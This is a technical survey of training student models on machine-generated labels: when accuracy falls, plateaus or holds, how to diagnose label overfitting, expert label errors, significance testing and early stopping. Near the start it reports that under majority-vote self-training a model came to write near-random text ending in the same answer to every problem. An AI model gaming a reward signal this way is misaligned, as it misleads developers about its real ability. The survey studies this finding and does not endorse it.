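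Each step used 16 problems, so a full pass over DAPO takes about 1,087 steps. The decline began before the first pass ended, so memorisation of individual wrong labels cannot have caused it. On MATH, an easier set of 12,000 problems, a similar collapse came only after more than two passes. Just as accuracy collapsed, the model's agreement with itself jumped, because it had started to write almost random text followed by the same final answer to every problem.

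*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) offers a proof that majority-vote rewards push the probability of the model's likeliest answer towards 1, whether that answer is right or wrong. As an illustration, suppose that each round of training doubles the weight of the majority answer and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1:

| Round | Problem A: right answer starts in second place | Problem B: right answer starts in first place |
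|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 40% |
| 1 | 21% | 57% |
| 2 | 14% | 73% |
| 3 | 8% | 84% |

(In both problems, the leading answer starts at 40% and two others at 30% each.)

The paper presents the proof as an explanation of the collapse, but the proof deals with one problem at a time. Taken alone, it predicts that accuracy will settle at the share of problems on which the right answer was the most common before training. This ceiling can be well above the model's starting accuracy. Shafayat and colleagues saw a similar result when they trained on the 30 problems of a single competition, AIME 2024. On nearly every problem, the model ended up giving the same answer at each attempt, but its accuracy stayed high.

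A collapse requires a shortcut that works across problems, such as giving the same answer to all of them. Shafayat and colleagues conjecture that a steady supply of new problems encourages such a shortcut, whereas with only 30 problems, the model's answers to each one soon become consistent and it has nothing left to learn. If so, the number of examples is part of the cause. But they compared very different sets of problems, so the conjecture remains untested.

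In a control more relevant to ordinary fine-tuning, they had the original model vote once on every problem before training and kept those labels fixed. Training remained stable, and accuracy reached about the same level as the best result with labels that changed as the student trained. Many of the fixed labels were presumably wrong, so wrong labels alone did not cause the collapse. The collapse depended on the changing labels, so it is weak evidence about what happens with a fixed labeller. Training only on the easiest third of DAPO also prevented the collapse for three passes, even when the researchers identified the easy problems by how often the majority answer appeared.

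Other models also collapse. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports sharp declines in majority-vote training for three Qwen models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, while a variant that also uses rephrased questions remained stable. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained several models on 1,024 problems each. Only the mathematics-specialised Qwen model improved. A general Qwen model with 3 billion parameters gained on science questions for a while but collapsed after 500 steps, and the remaining models failed altogether.

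The student model's earlier training seems to explain much of this difference. Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, which had failed, on worked solutions that included the reasoning. It then improved under majority-vote training, and improved more if they had first continued its pretraining on 52 billion tokens (word fragments) of mathematical text. Fine-tuning on final solutions without the reasoning did not help.

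They also tested fixed wrong labels by replacing the correct answer with the model's own most frequent wrong answer for a random share of 2,048 problems. With up to 30% of answers wrong, most models did about as well as with none. The Qwen models still gained on mathematics and science with 70% wrong, while Llama got worse at 50% and above. Earlier work had found that even random rewards can sometimes match correct ones, so the gains at 70% may owe little to the labels. In October 2026, *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* still described when training without true labels works as "unsettled".

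### Plateaus below the human-label score

The evidence for a plateau comes from more ordinary fine-tuning. The accuracy of Lu and Smith's RoBERTa students levelled off early on four text tasks. Compared with training on true labels, the students lost almost no accuracy on film reviews but much more on the two tasks with the most uneven classes. In sorting statements from party manifestos by political stance, they reached 83.6% with true labels, 66.0% with labels from the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and 71.5% with labels from the 7-billion-parameter version. In distinguishing hate speech from merely offensive language in tweets, they reached 91.1% with true labels, and the larger model's labels gave a worse result (83.9%) than the smaller model's (86.9%).

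Students trained on generated labels also varied more from run to run. Lu and Smith trained each student five times and measured the share of test items that got the same answer every time. For the manifestos, that share was 82% with true labels, 50% with the smaller labeller's labels and 30% with the larger one's. For the tweets, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.2 points with true labels and 5.3 points with the larger labeller's. With that much variation, a drop of two or three points between one training size and the next means little unless several runs show it.

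Lu and Smith tried two remedies on the larger labeller's output. In the first, they measured how uncertain the labeller was about each text x by the entropy of its class probabilities:

$$H(x) = -\sum_y p(y \mid x)\,\log p(y \mid x)$$

Entropy is zero when the labeller gives one class a probability of 1, and highest when it gives every class the same probability. In the method they call filtering, they replaced the most uncertain 5% or 25% of labels with true ones, rather than discarding them. In the second remedy, which they call a consistency ensemble, they had the labeller classify each text several times with different examples in the prompt, and replaced any label that changed.

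| Task | True labels | Generated labels | Uncertain labels replaced | Inconsistent labels replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 93.8% | 93.0% | 93.3% | 93.5% |
| Product categories | 96.3% | 92.7% | 91.8% | 95.1% |
| Party manifestos | 83.6% | 71.5% | 71.1% | 81.6% |
| Offensive tweets | 91.1% | 83.9% | 81.6% | 89.2% |

They state in their introduction that the two remedies recover 60 to 75% of the gap to true labels. The accuracies support this only for the consistency ensemble, which closed between 57% and 84% of the gap. Replacing the most uncertain labels left accuracy slightly lower on three of the four tasks. Those drops are mostly within the variation between runs, but correcting labels helped strikingly little. The most damaging errors may be ones that the labeller makes with confidence. The ensemble needs several queries per text and a human label for every text on which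 the answers differ, so some of its advantage may come from using more human labels.

*Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection* (Weng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed learning curve, on a task very close to the pneumonia example. The task is to classify whether an alert word in a radiology report, such as "fracture" or "tumor", names a possible finding or one that the radiologist has ruled out. Three language models labelled the reports. The researchers then fine-tuned three kinds of small language model on these labels at 28 training sizes, from 42 to 4,200 reports, and repeated each setting with three different samples.

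Human labels gave better students at every scale. The average difference in F1 was 0.042 with up to 840 reports and 0.022 with 1,260 or more. Over the same range, the students caught up with their labellers:

| Labeller | Labeller's own F1 | Students minus labeller, 42–840 reports | Students minus labeller, 1,260–4,200 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Chat | 0.974 | −0.056 | −0.007 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.957 | −0.043 | +0.006 |
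| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.950 | −0.032 | +0.005 |

None of the differences in the last column is statistically significant. This would be expected of students that start out less accurate than their labellers and learn to imitate them. Their accuracy rose towards the labeller's level, while students trained on human labels could reach a higher F1 of about 0.98.

Copied mistakes explain only part of the remaining gap. Weng and colleagues looked at 29 alert words that one student got right when trained on human labels and wrong when trained on GPT-5.3 Chat's. GPT-5.3 Chat had made the same mistake on 13 of them and was right on the other 16. Another student, BERT, recognised 97% of negations written in a compact notation, such as "(–) Metastasis", after training on human labels, but only 66% after training on GPT-5.3 Chat's. GPT-5.3 Chat itself recognised 97%, so copied mistakes can't explain that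 loss, and the study doesn't establish what does.

The two studies that found a plateau don't show that accuracy would hold at 50,000 examples, because they stop at 5,000 and 4,200. In the made-up example of a labeller with an 8% error rate, accuracy was still rising slightly at 5,000 reports but had fallen by 50,000. Weng and colleagues also stopped each run early, which may have hidden some damage. The curve in Intel's study of a ticket-sorting model flattened too, but a language model, not experts, had labelled its test set.

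### Continued gains and parity

Accuracy can keep rising over a very wide range if the errors are few and random. Beck, Bidinosti and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating classification learning curves for automatically generated and labelled plant images*, used photographs of nine crops and weeds from a robot that labels each picture as it takes it. Such labels are generated but almost free of errors, because the robot photographs known plants. The researchers trained an image classifier on between 90 and 90,000 pictures, then repeated this after replacing 5% of the training labels with a random wrong species. Above about 900 pictures, the error rate L follows a power law in the number of pictures N:

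$$L(N) = c\,N^{\alpha}$$

The exponent α was about −0.62 with the original labels and about −0.38 with 5% of the labels wrong. Halving the error rate therefore takes 2^(1/0.62), or about 3.1, times as many pictures with clean labels, and about 6.3 times as many with the wrong labels mixed in. More data still helps, which agrees with the earlier result that uniform random errors leave the best rule unchanged, but even a small share of random errors greatly increases the number of pictures needed for each further improvement.

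For social science, Pangakis and Wolken (2024), in *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation*, compared human labels with GPT-4's on 14 tasks, such as finding speeches about immigration. Across the tasks and models, the median gap in F1 between students trained on 1,000 labels of each kind was only 0.039. How good that looks depends on the measure. These are the median scores for BERT:

| Training labels | Accuracy | F1 | Precision | Recall |
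|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 human | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 human | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| 1,000 from GPT-4 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.74 |

Students trained on GPT-4's labels had much higher F1 than those trained on 250 human labels, but slightly lower accuracy, because they found more of the true cases but raised many more false alarms, as GPT-4 itself did. When Pangakis and Wolken first wrote their prompts, GPT-4 labeled any speech that mentioned a foreign country as being about immigration. They corrected that instruction, but GPT-4 still tended to give too many positive labels, and so did the students trained on them. In identifying references to political groups, BERT's F1 was 0.62 with human labels and 0.34 with GPT-4's. More labels from the same prompt would probably not have fixed this, but the study cannot confirm that because it did not vary the number of GPT-4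 labels.

Marini, Marchesin and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic labels are as effective as manual labels in digital pathology*, found parity between the two kinds of label on 10,604 images of tissue from patients with coeliac disease, lung cancer or colon cancer. They first replaced a random share of the human labels with wrong ones. For coeliac disease, a two-class task, their best model's F1 was 0.914 with clean labels, 0.906 with 10% wrong and 0.879 with 20% wrong. It fell to 0.480 with 50% wrong, as expected, since the labels then carry no information. For lung tissue, which has four classes, 20% wrong labels did no measurable harm, and the model still reached 0.643 with 50% wrong.

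They then trained on labels from a program that reads the pathologists' written reports. Its labels had an F1 of at least 0.944 for each disease, and for coeliac disease and lung cancer the resulting students did not differ significantly from those trained on human labels. The low error rates help explain this, and the type of input probably does too. The labeller tends to make mistakes on long reports with many side details, but the student sees only the image, which may offer few clues to how long or detailed the report was. Errors that follow a clear pattern in the text can therefore be close to random noise for the student. In the pneumonia example, labeller and student read the same sentences, so the student can learn the pattern in the errors. Marini and colleagues did not vary the number of images for each disease, so their results show that the labels were good enough but not whether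 more of them would keep helping.

A large volume of training data seems to make up for poorer labels in *Good Enough?* (Jaus, Marinov and colleagues, 2025), a study of models that outline organs in CT scans. The researchers used seven existing models to label four collections of between 100 and 5,200 scans. They then trained new models on those labels and compared the new models' outlines with each collection's original labels. Better training labels generally produced more accurate models. In the smallest collections, improving labels that were already good still brought clear gains. In the largest, accuracy levelled off early as labels improved, and Jaus and colleagues conclude that quantity compensates for quality there.

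But the collections differ in more than size. They cover different organs, and models produced most of the original labels in the largest one, with people correcting the doubtful cases. Training also ran for 250,000 batches on every collection, so each scan in the smallest came up about 50 times as often as one in the largest. This gave students trained on small collections far more opportunity to memorise errors in individual scans. Separating these explanations would require training on subsets of a single collection. Even in the largest collection, low-quality labels produced poor models, and the researchers advise against relying on such labels for models that go straight into use.

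### What separates a fall from a plateau

A plateau is better documented than a fall. The table puts the studies side by side:

| Study | Task | Labeller | Generated examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedderich and Klakow | names in news text | lists of names | about 1,000–100,000 words per pass | rise, then fall |
| Meng and colleagues | reviews, sentence pairs | CTRL, writing texts to fit labels | up to 10,000 texts | rise, then slight fall |
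| Shafayat and colleagues | mathematics | the student's own majority vote | 919–17,398 problems | rise, then collapse on the largest set |
| Rahman and colleagues | mathematics, science | the student's own majority vote | 1,024 problems | gain for one model, failure or collapse for others |
| Lu and Smith | four text tasks | Qwen2.5 | up to 5,000 texts | plateau |
| Weng and colleagues | negation in radiology reports | three language models | 42–4,200 reports | rise to the labeller's level, below human labels |
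| Beck and colleagues | plant photographs | robot, with 5% random errors added | 90–90,000 pictures | continued but slower gain |
| Pangakis and Wolken | 14 social-science tasks | GPT-4 | 1,000 texts | near parity by F1 |
| Marini and colleagues | tissue images | program that reads reports | one size per disease | parity |
| Jaus and colleagues | organs in CT scans | seven image models | 100–5,200 scans, in four collections | label quality matters less in the largest |

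For a fixed labeller, the evidence that accuracy falls comes from just two experiments. One changed the balance between human and generated labels, and in the other the added examples got worse. OpenAI's reward-modelling runs, where accuracy fell within a single pass, remain the cleanest case. Accuracy has plateaued with several labellers and tasks, and in repeated runs.

A low error rate limits the damage from imitating generated labels, which helps explain the good results on tissue images and the small remaining gap on radiology reports. At higher error rates, the damage depends on whether the student model can predict the errors from its own input. Random errors slowed progress on the plant photographs but did not stop it, whereas students trained on GPT-4's labels learned its tendency to answer yes.

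A student that is strong before fine-tuning can take longer to learn wrong labels, as the mathematics-specialised Qwen model did. But only a student that is more accurate than its labels can permanently lose accuracy by imitating them. Weng and colleagues' students began far less accurate than their labellers, so they were not at risk of this loss, while the classifier that had already learned from 128 human-labelled examples per class got worse. Accuracy is therefore most likely to fall when a capable model learns from a much weaker labeller, and few published learning curves cover that case.

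The quality of the added examples is the easiest condition to overlook. Developers often start with the texts on which the labeller is most confident, then lower the confidence threshold to get more, so the error rate rises as the training set grows. A plot of accuracy against training set size then combines the effects of more data and worse labels. Drawing every training set at random from the same pool would keep the error rate constant, so any remaining fall in accuracy would have to come from something other than worse labels.

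## How can one tell label overfitting from other causes of a lower expert score?

A student can lose points on an expert test set without having learned anything wrong from its labeller. Suppose a team increases its generated pneumonia reports from 5,000 to 50,000, and expert accuracy drops from 90% to 88%. The student may have learned the labeller's mistakes, but there are at least six other possible causes:

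| Possible cause | What one would then expect |
|---|---|
| The student learned the labeller's mistakes | It repeats the labeller's wrong answers on new items more often as training grows |
| The expert set holds different kinds of input | A student trained on expert labels for the same inputs also scores lower there |
| The experts define the classes differently | Disagreements cluster on borderline items and shrink once everyone uses one written definition |
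| Fine-tuning erased earlier abilities | Scores on unrelated tasks fall too, even with correct training labels |
| More examples also meant more update steps | The drop disappears when all runs have the same number of updates |
| The expert labels contain errors | On re-reading, experts often side with the student |
| The test set is too small | The drop shrinks or reverses on other test items |

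Forgetting and extra updates can harm a student even if all its labels are correct. One can check for forgetting by testing the student on unrelated tasks before and after fine-tuning. One can check for the effect of extra updates by training longer on the smaller set, as Khan and Misri did in the Intel study.

If a model's agreement with the labeller falls along with its expert score, imitation of the labeller is an unlikely cause. In *Student-Guided Teacher Distillation for Efficient LLM Task Routing* (2026), a small model learned from a larger one to sort requests into 60 categories. One version matched the larger model on 153 of 200 test requests. A later version, trained on about ten times as many examples, matched it less often, whereas better imitation would have increased the number of matches. The paper lists duplicated examples, uncertain labels, a mismatch between data sources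 and faulty training targets as suspected causes.

### Different inputs: the case of ICLabel

*ICLabel* (Pion-Tonachini, Kreutz-Delgado and Makeig, 2019) considers several explanations for a lower expert score. The classifier sorts the separate signals in a brain-wave recording into seven classes, such as brain, eye, muscle and heart. Its training labels came from more than 250 volunteers on a website, many of unknown skill, so they were not generated labels in the strict sense. Six experts labelled another 130 signals for the final test, and the classifier scored lower on these than on held-out signals with volunteer labels.

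The researchers named three possible reasons for the lower expert score. The classifier might have overfitted, the volunteers and experts might label differently, or 130 signals and six experts might be too few for a reliable score. They thought overfitting was unlikely because they had stopped training early and tested on held-out data. But both safeguards relied on the volunteers' labels, so they protect against memorising individual wrong labels but not against learning a mistake that many volunteers make.

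The inputs differed too, which alone could explain a lower score. The test signals came from five studies that the researchers chose for their different equipment, experiments and processing, to see how well the classifier would generalise.

The small size of the test set also matters more than one would expect from the figure of 130. The main measure, balanced accuracy, averages the share of right answers in each class, and the experts found only one heart signal. In the seven-class comparison, where the classifier scored 59.7%, that one signal therefore determines a seventh of the maximum score, or 14 percentage points.

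One could separate these causes by having experts label some of the held-out signals that volunteers labelled. If the classifier scored equally well against both sets of labels, the different inputs would probably explain its lower test score.

One can also measure how much the gap between two test sets grows after adding training data. Thankaraj, Abbas and colleagues do this in *Synthetic Data and the Rise of Spiky Intelligence* for synthetic data that resembles a benchmark. They subtract the gap for a model trained without the extra data, to exclude any difference that was already there. In their experiments, the extra data inflated the benchmark score. A growing gap can therefore mean that the in-distribution score is too high, even if the expert score has not fallen.

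### A different definition of the classes

In the chest X-ray study by Zhang and colleagues, the protocol required GPT-4o to label a report "diseased" if it mentioned any definite or possible finding in 14 categories. A student model that learned to count the minor findings the radiologist ignored would score lower against the radiologist's labels, even though it followed the protocol.

But only three of the 15 disagreements were reports that GPT-4o alone labeled as diseased, so minor findings were probably not the main cause. The effect on a student model's accuracy on expert labels is also unknown, because the researchers tested their image classifiers only against GPT-4o's labels.

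The result also depends on what the expert looks at. *Deep transfer learning to quantify pleural effusion severity in chest X-rays* compared 200 rule-based labels for fluid around the lungs with two expert references. The labels differed from a radiologist's reading of the written reports in 6.5% of cases, and from a physician's reading of the X-rays in 11.0%, mainly over whether the amount of fluid was small or moderate. According to *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models*, radiologists usually report what matters for the immediate clinical question and often omit borderline findings, which a labeller that reads only the reports cannot detect.

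A student model learns the labeller's threshold and applies it to new items, whether that threshold reflects a different definition or a systematic error. To tell which it is, experts have to agree on a written definition and use it to relabel the disputed items.

### Errors in the expert labels

Even well-known test sets contain many wrong labels. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used software to flag suspicious labels in ten test sets and had five crowd workers review each flagged item selected for checking. They estimated that, on average, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong. Experts then reviewed a sample of ImageNet images that the software had not flagged and found problems with 16% of them. In more than half of these cases, the original label was right but a second one also applied. These findings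 raised the estimate for ImageNet from 6% to nearly 20%.

Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled*, compared this correction with an earlier one, which found 15.7% incorrect. The two corrections agree for only 86% of the images on whether the original label is right.

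Error rates can be much higher where the answers are complex. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, had experts check two benchmarks in which a model must turn a question into a database query:

| Test set | Content | Items with errors | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 0.15% | Northcutt and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | small photographs | 0.54% | Northcutt and colleagues |
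| IMDB | film reviews | 2.9% | Northcutt and colleagues |
| QuickDraw | drawings | 10.1% | Northcutt and colleagues |
| ImageNet | photographs | about 12% | Volkov and colleagues |
| BIRD Mini-Dev | database queries | 52.8% | Jin and Zhu |
| Spider 2.0-Snow | database queries | 62.8% | Jin and Zhu |

When Jin and Zhu corrected the errors in a sample of 100 BIRD items and re-tested 16 AI agents, some agents moved up or down by as many as nine places in the ranking. One rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to first.

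Random errors in the expert labels cannot turn a rise in accuracy into a fall. With two classes, if a share q of the expert labels is wrong at random, a student with true accuracy A has an expected score of

$$\text{measured accuracy} = q + (1-2q)\,A$$

With a random expert error rate of q = 0.05, a true fall in accuracy from 90% to 88% appears as a fall from 86.0% to 84.2%. The noise slightly shrinks the fall but doesn't reverse it. Systematic expert errors are more troublesome. If experts regularly overlook something that the labeller catches, a student that learns to catch it will lose points for correct answers.

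Radiologists differ in consistent ways. *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* measured how well they agreed on six findings in about 1,100 chest X-rays, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Individual readers scored between 0.18 and 0.51, often because they set different thresholds for calling something abnormal. In *Automated abnormality classification of chest radiographs using deep convolutional neural networks*, labels that a program extracted from reports matched the majority vote of three radiologists on 97.0% of X-rays, while individual readers matched one another on 94.8%. A single radiologist's label may therefore be no more reliable than a generated one.

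Items that good models get wrong tend to have more label errors. Guo tested 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, and all of them got the same 1,892 images wrong. Of those for which the relabelling gave a clear result, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all images. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected set of questions about long documents, also found that errors were concentrated in questions that one system had answered confidently but scored zero on.

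Experts should re-read the items where their labels differ from the labeller's or the student's before anyone counts those items as the labeller's or student's mistakes. They should also re-read a random sample of the items where the labels agree. If they re-read only the disagreements, their corrections can only raise the model's score, because mistakes that the expert and the model share stay hidden.

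### Too few test items

Whether a two-point drop means anything depends on the number of test items. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of an accuracy p measured on n independent items as

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{200}} \approx 0.021$$

At 90% accuracy on 200 items, the standard error is 2.1 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 86% to 94%. If each student were tested on a separate set of 200 items, the difference between two scores would have a standard error of about 3.1 points, so a two-point drop could easily be due to chance. Each student would need about 1,900 items for that drop to be statistically significant.

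Comparing the students on the same items can reveal smaller differences, because items that both get right or both get wrong no longer add noise. Let b be the number of items that only the earlier student gets right, and c the number that only the later one gets right. The drop is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

How convincing a drop is then depends on how many items changed in each direction:

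| Items lost (b) | Items gained (c) | Drop on 200 items | Paired standard error | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 2 points | 1.0 | 0.125 |
| 12 | 8 | 2 points | 2.2 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 2 | 4 points | 1.7 | 0.04 |

The p-value is the chance of a split at least this uneven if each changed item were equally likely to be a loss or a gain. In the first row, the drop is twice its standard error, which many people would call significant, but all four changed items could easily be losses by chance. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual error bars are often far too small when there are fewer than a few hundred items. Even in a paired comparison, a drop on 200 items must be at least three points (six losses and no gains) to reach the usual 5% threshold.

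A test set of related items is less informative than one with the same number of unrelated items. Miller reports that the standard error on a reading test with many questions about each passage tripled after accounting for the shared passages. Several reports about one patient could have a similar effect.

Averaging over several saved models from the same run can help when a student's answers fluctuate during training. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared two training runs on 500 programming tasks. In a paired comparison, the difference was 1.7 standard errors with one saved model from each run, and 3.5 after averaging over five consecutive ones. Wang also cautions against trusting a smooth training curve, because every point on it uses the same test items and the curve therefore cannot show how much the result would change with different ones. Lu and Smith's experiments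 showed that students trained with different random seeds can also vary widely, so a single pair of students is not enough.

### Which labels does the student match better?

A quick check is to score the student against both the generated and the expert labels on the same held-out items. Suppose there are two classes, the labeller flips 20% of labels at random, and the student is truly right on 95% of items. It matches the generated label when both are right or both are wrong:

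$$0.95 \times 0.80 + 0.05 \times 0.20 = 0.77$$

The student scores 95% against the experts and 77% against the generated labels. A student that has learned systematic errors can instead score higher against the generated labels. Suppose the labeller is again wrong on 20% of items, and the student is right on only 20% of those items but on 97% of the rest. The student then scores 81.6% against the experts and 93.6% against the generated labels.

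For any number of classes, the difference between the two scores is

$$\text{agreement with labeller} - \text{expert accuracy} = e\,(r - b)$$

where e is the labeller's error rate, r is the share of its mistakes that the student repeats, and b is the share of those items that the student gets right. With two classes, the difference becomes positive when the student repeats more than half of the labeller's mistakes. The sign is therefore a crude test. A student that used to repeat 10% of the mistakes and now repeats 40% has learned many of them but still scores higher against the experts.

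Burns and colleagues saw a negative difference in some of the cases where their confidence loss worked best, meaning that the student models matched the true labels more often than they matched the labeller's.

When validation labels are generated the same way as training labels, validation accuracy does not show whether a model has learned the errors in those labels. In *The Achilles' Heel of AI*, Cook and Klawa (2025) added systematic errors to the training labels of an image model. When they added the same errors to the validation labels, validation accuracy stayed high even with 25% of the labels wrong, although true performance had fallen. They describe the experiment only briefly, so it is more useful as an illustration of the problem than as evidence of its size.

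*Training Lightweight Gaze Models without Target Gaze Annotation* (2026) likewise warns that a student can fit its teacher well and still predict poorly where people are looking. Across ten sources of generated labels, the labels' error against human annotation predicted the students' test error much better than fit to the teacher did, with a rank correlation of about 0.9.

### The repeated-error test

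The most direct test for imitation looks only at items the labeller gets wrong, and asks whether the student gives the same wrong answers more often as training grows:

1. Run the labeller on the expert-labelled test items, using the same rules or prompt as for the training data. Keep these items out of training.
2. Have experts re-read the items where the generated and expert labels differ, without telling them which label is which. Add a random sample of the other items.
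3. Separate the items that the labeller still gets wrong from the rest.
4. Train students on random samples of increasing size from one pool of generated labels, with several seeds per size and the same number of updates.
5. For each student, measure how often it repeats the labeller's wrong answers, and how accurate it is on the remaining items.
6. Train control students on the same inputs and with the same settings, but with expert labels, and take the same two measurements.

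The controls are necessary because student and labeller may share a mistake simply because the item is hard. For the pneumonia student from the earlier made-up example, the results might look like this, with invented figures for the control:

| Training reports | Student repeats labeller's mistakes | Control repeats them | Student right where labeller is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 30% | 28% | 93% |
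| 5,000 | 60% | 20% | 96% |
| 50,000 | 95% | 12% | 97% |

The student gets worse only on items its labeller gets wrong, while the control improves on those same items, as expected if the student is imitating its labeller. If the control also got worse, the likely causes would be forgetting, too many updates or unfamiliar inputs. If only the student got worse, but on both groups of items, memorisation of random errors would be more likely.

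Expert labels for 50,000 reports are rarely affordable, but the two curves may already separate at the smaller sizes. If the team suspects that a particular pattern is mislabeled, such as "clear of pneumonia", it can search for every training report containing that phrase, correct only those labels, and retrain.

The test needs more expert labels than measuring accuracy does, because it uses only the items the labeller got wrong. If the labeller is wrong on 8% of items, 200 test items contain only 16 of its mistakes, and a repeat rate of 50% has a standard error of 12.5 points. With 1,250 items, there are about 100 mistakes and the standard error falls to 5 points.

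The test items must also be new to the student. In *Distilling Directional Verification*, Seo and Lim (2026) trained small language models to name a person's child, using labels chosen by larger models. After the researchers matched each answer to the closest name on a list, the students reproduced about 97.7% of their labels, whether 54% or 92% of those labels were correct. But the students had trained on these same questions, so the result measures how well they memorised their labels, not whether they would make their labellers' mistakes on new questions.

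Northcutt and colleagues ran something close to a repeated-error test on new items in their study of ImageNet. They ranked 34 image classifiers using only test images whose original label was wrong and had a clear correction. NASNet, a large network, ranked first against the original wrong labels and 29th against the corrected ones. The much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first. Classifiers that predicted more of the wrong labels tended to predict fewer of the corrected ones, even though none had trained on these images.

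This suggests that the larger classifiers had learned regular mistakes in ImageNet's labels, but Northcutt and colleagues leave the cause open. The classifiers may have picked up the mistakes from the training labels. Developers may also have kept the designs that scored best on the flawed validation labels, which would favour the same mistakes even if no classifier learned them in training. Retraining the same 34 designs on corrected training labels would help separate these explanations.

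## How far do early stopping, robust losses and filtering get without expert labels?

The repeated-error test needs more expert labels than many teams have. A team without them can stop training early, limit what the student can fit, or discard doubtful labels. These methods work well against random errors, which a network usually learns late and one at a time. They help much less with a labeller's systematic errors, which a student can learn along with the task.

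### Early stopping and why it can work

In early stopping, the developer saves the student at regular intervals, scores each saved version on a validation set and keeps the best one. Training usually ends once the score has not improved for a fixed number of checks, known as the patience.

Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, proved that stopping early can work even for a network large enough to memorise every label. Their theorem assumes that the inputs form tight clusters and that all items in a cluster have the same true class. The classes are numbers between −1 and 1, at least δ apart. Up to a share ρ of the labels in each cluster may be wrong, in any pattern. The network has one hidden layer, starts from random weights and learns by gradient descent on the squared error. If it is wide enough, the clusters are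 tight enough and

$$\rho \le \frac{\delta}{8}$$

then after a limited number of steps it very probably gives the true class for every input in every cluster, including the training items with wrong labels.

With two classes at −1 and 1, δ is 2, so up to a quarter of the labels in each cluster may be wrong. With ten evenly spaced classes, δ is 2/9 and the limit drops to about 2.8%. Real networks tolerate much more. When Li and colleagues replaced half of the MNIST training labels with random digits and stopped early, the network still predicted the true digit for nearly all the training images.

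The proof depends on how far the weights have to move. To give different labels to two nearly identical reports, a network must turn a tiny difference in input into a large difference in output. Li and colleagues show that the minimum distance the weights must move grows roughly as δ/ε, where δ is the difference between the two labels and ε is the distance between the two inputs. Memorising an exception therefore moves the weights further than learning the shared pattern does.

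Systematic errors can fall outside the theorem because its limit on wrong labels applies to each cluster separately. If the reports that say "clear of pneumonia" form their own cluster, every label in it is wrong and the theorem gives no guarantee. If they share a cluster with other reports that rule out pneumonia, and make up a tenth of it, they stay under the limit of a quarter and the network at first predicts the correct label for them. The theorem covers only random starting weights, but a pretrained student probably represents these reports as similar to the others that rule out pneumonia, which would help explain why it is at first correct where its labeller is wrong.

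### Training on raw image searches

With early stopping, training on a large set of poor labels can produce a more accurate model than training on a small set of good ones. In *Image recognition from raw labels collected without annotators*, Yilmaz and Heckel (2020) searched Flickr for the names of 100 ImageNet classes and used the search terms as labels. This gave them 1.45 million images, compared with 130,000 in the clean training set. Depending on the class, only 10 to 50% of the labels were right. ResNet-50 had an error rate of 15% after training on the clean set and 10.56% after about 60 passes over the Flickr images.

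They repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 with 426,500 raw images, about half of them mislabelled, and 50,000 clean ones. All six networks did better with the raw labels, by 5.3 to 8.3 percentage points.

The raw sets were so large that they probably contained more correct labels than the clean sets (about 213,000 against 50,000 for CIFAR-10). The study therefore shows that quantity can make up for random-looking errors, not that early stopping makes a poor label as good as a clean one. The gain on CIFAR-10 also looks smaller against a stronger baseline. With clean labels, the researchers' own networks reached at most 87.6%, but a published model they cite reached 93%. Their best result with raw labels was 94.15%.

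The label errors were also fairly harmless. Many mislabelled images, such as a screenshot labelled "dog", had nothing to do with any of the ten classes, so they had little effect on how the network distinguished dogs from cats. When Yilmaz and Heckel used ImageNet classes with overlapping meanings, the networks made many errors on those classes. A search term that regularly returns pictures of a neighbouring class produces systematic errors, which early stopping didn't remove.

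The reported accuracies are the best that each network reached during training, so choosing when to stop required correct labels. For practical use, Yilmaz and Heckel suggest monitoring a small clean subset of the training data and stopping when the network fits nearly all of it. On CIFAR-10, this happened after about 30 passes, when the network matched almost 100% of a clean subset and about 65% of all training labels. If exactly half of the labels were wrong, the network had already fitted about 30% of the wrong ones, so it memorises some wrong labels even when the stopping point is well chosen.

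### When to stop without clean labels

Without clean labels, early stopping can use a held-out set of generated labels. This can identify when to stop if the label errors are random, but if they are systematic, a model scores higher by reproducing them. On OpenAI's language datasets, stopping on generated labels achieved only about a third of the gain possible with true labels.

Holding back labels also leaves fewer for training. Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025), in *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, avoid this by watching the student's answers on the training set itself. Their method, Label Wave, counts how many answers changed since the previous pass:

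$$\mathrm{PC}_t = \sum_i \mathbf{1}\big[\hat y_i^{\,t} \neq \hat y_i^{\,t-1}\big]$$

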